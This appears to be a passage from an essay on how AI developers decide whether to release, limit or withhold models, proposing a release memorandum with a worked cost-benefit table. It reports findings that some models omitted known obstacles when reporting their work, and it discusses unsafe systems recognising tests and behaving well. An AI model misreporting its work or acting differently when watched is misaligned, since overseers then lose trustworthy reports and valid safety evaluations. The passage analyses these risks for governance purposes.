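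Withholding a model also loses little if a better one is coming soon. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a smaller model, GPT-6.2 Sol, for professional use on 17 November. If GPT-6.1 had come out on 1 October, its 10% gain would have lasted about seven weeks, a benefit equivalent to about five days of general access. In September, OpenAI could not have been certain of the November date, but it knew its own development plans.

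The GPT-6.2 models had regressions too. The newsletter review *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's findings that both were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work, and that they had become less resistant to misuse. OpenAI adjusted how the models refuse high-risk requests and planned to offer reduced refusals of cyber requests to a smaller group than before. It also judged GPT-6.2 Astra to be its first public model to reach the "High" level for AI self-improvement, and strengthened its monitoring.

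The two decisions are consistent if GPT-6.1's regressions were worse, if GPT-6.2 brought larger benefits, or if the new safeguards reduced the risk enough. But Jain's explanation included no figure for the bar, so outsiders can't tell which of these applies. A stated limit, such as the largest acceptable rise in unauthorised actions for a given gain in usefulness, would have let them check whether the decisions were consistent.

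### Models that may stay inside the companies

In late November, Axios reported that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic thought some unreleased models might never be safe to release. According to unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026), the options under discussion included keeping the strongest models for internal use, allowing only particular uses such as science and mathematics, and stopping the training of new models. Exame notes that neither company had announced such a decision for its whole next generation of models.

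Anthropic told Axios that internal use is not safe either, and that it would delay a release if necessary, even at a commercial loss. The running example, however, scores delay at 0, which assumes that an unreleased system does no harm. If the developer kept using the system internally and this caused 5% of the harm of general access, delay would be worth −0.05x before counting any internal benefit. Limited access would then be better than delay until x reached 8 instead of 4. A developer that delays a release should therefore state what it will do with the system in the meantime.

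### What a release memorandum would contain

A release memorandum is a short document, written before the developer decides, that compares the options. It should list those the developer seriously considered, including restricting particular functions, and explain why it left any out. It should also state the period the comparison covers, because withholding a model has less effect as people find substitutes. Under the baseline rates in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, 62% of sophisticated attackers and 70% of defenders would still lack a substitute after six months, but only 15% and 25% would after two years.

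The memorandum should also say who is likely to gain, who might be harmed and which attackers the developer has in mind. Zhang argues that companies are often vague about attackers, and proposes describing them by their technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A p of 1.5% could be reasonable for a lone novice but far too low for a well-funded team with a year to work.

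Below is a specimen for the running example.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Who may use the system for the next six months |
| Options | General access with monitoring; limited access; delay, with internal use only for safety tests |
| Left out | Open weights, because the developer couldn't withdraw them; general access with dangerous functions restricted, until tests show how much harm remains |
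| Period | Six months of use, and all the harm it causes, even if that comes later |
| People counted | Customers, vetted users and anyone a failure could harm, with equal weight |
| Baseline | What customers and attackers could do with other systems |
| Ranges | p from 1% to 2%; H from 20 to 200; x from 0.2 to 4 |
| Scores | General access 1 − x; limited access 0.4 − 0.1x; delay 0 |
| Central case (p = 1.5%, H = 100) | General access −0.5; limited access 0.25; delay 0 |
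| Break-even values | General and limited access are equal at x = 0.67; limited access and delay at x = 4 |
| Choice | Limited access, which is at most 0.42 worse than the best option |
| What could reverse it | An H below 44, which favours general access; more than 27% of the harm remaining under limited access, which favours delay |
| Review | After six months, or sooner if a condition below applies |

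The reversal figures hold only if everything else stays at its central value. The developer should attach each board member's estimate of H so later readers can see whether the choice depended on one member's view.

The conditions for review should state which action follows from each result. In the central case, if an expert campaign like the earlier one fails to break the protections, p falls from 1.5% to 0.17% and the developer should move to general access. If the campaign succeeds, p rises to 12% and the developer should withdraw access. But if half of all unsafe systems would recognise the test and behave well, a failed campaign lowers p only to 0.92%, and limited access remains the best option. The memorandum should therefore require evidence about whether the system recognised the test before the developer widens access because of a clean result.

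Other conditions don't depend on that campaign. If engineers can restrict the dangerous functions while keeping 95% of the benefit and leaving less than 24% of the harm, the developer should switch to doing so. If a rival publishes comparable open weights, the developer should re-estimate the benefits and harms. Serious misuse by a vetted user would be a reason to re-estimate the harm that remains under limited access, and to suspend access if the new figure is above 27%.
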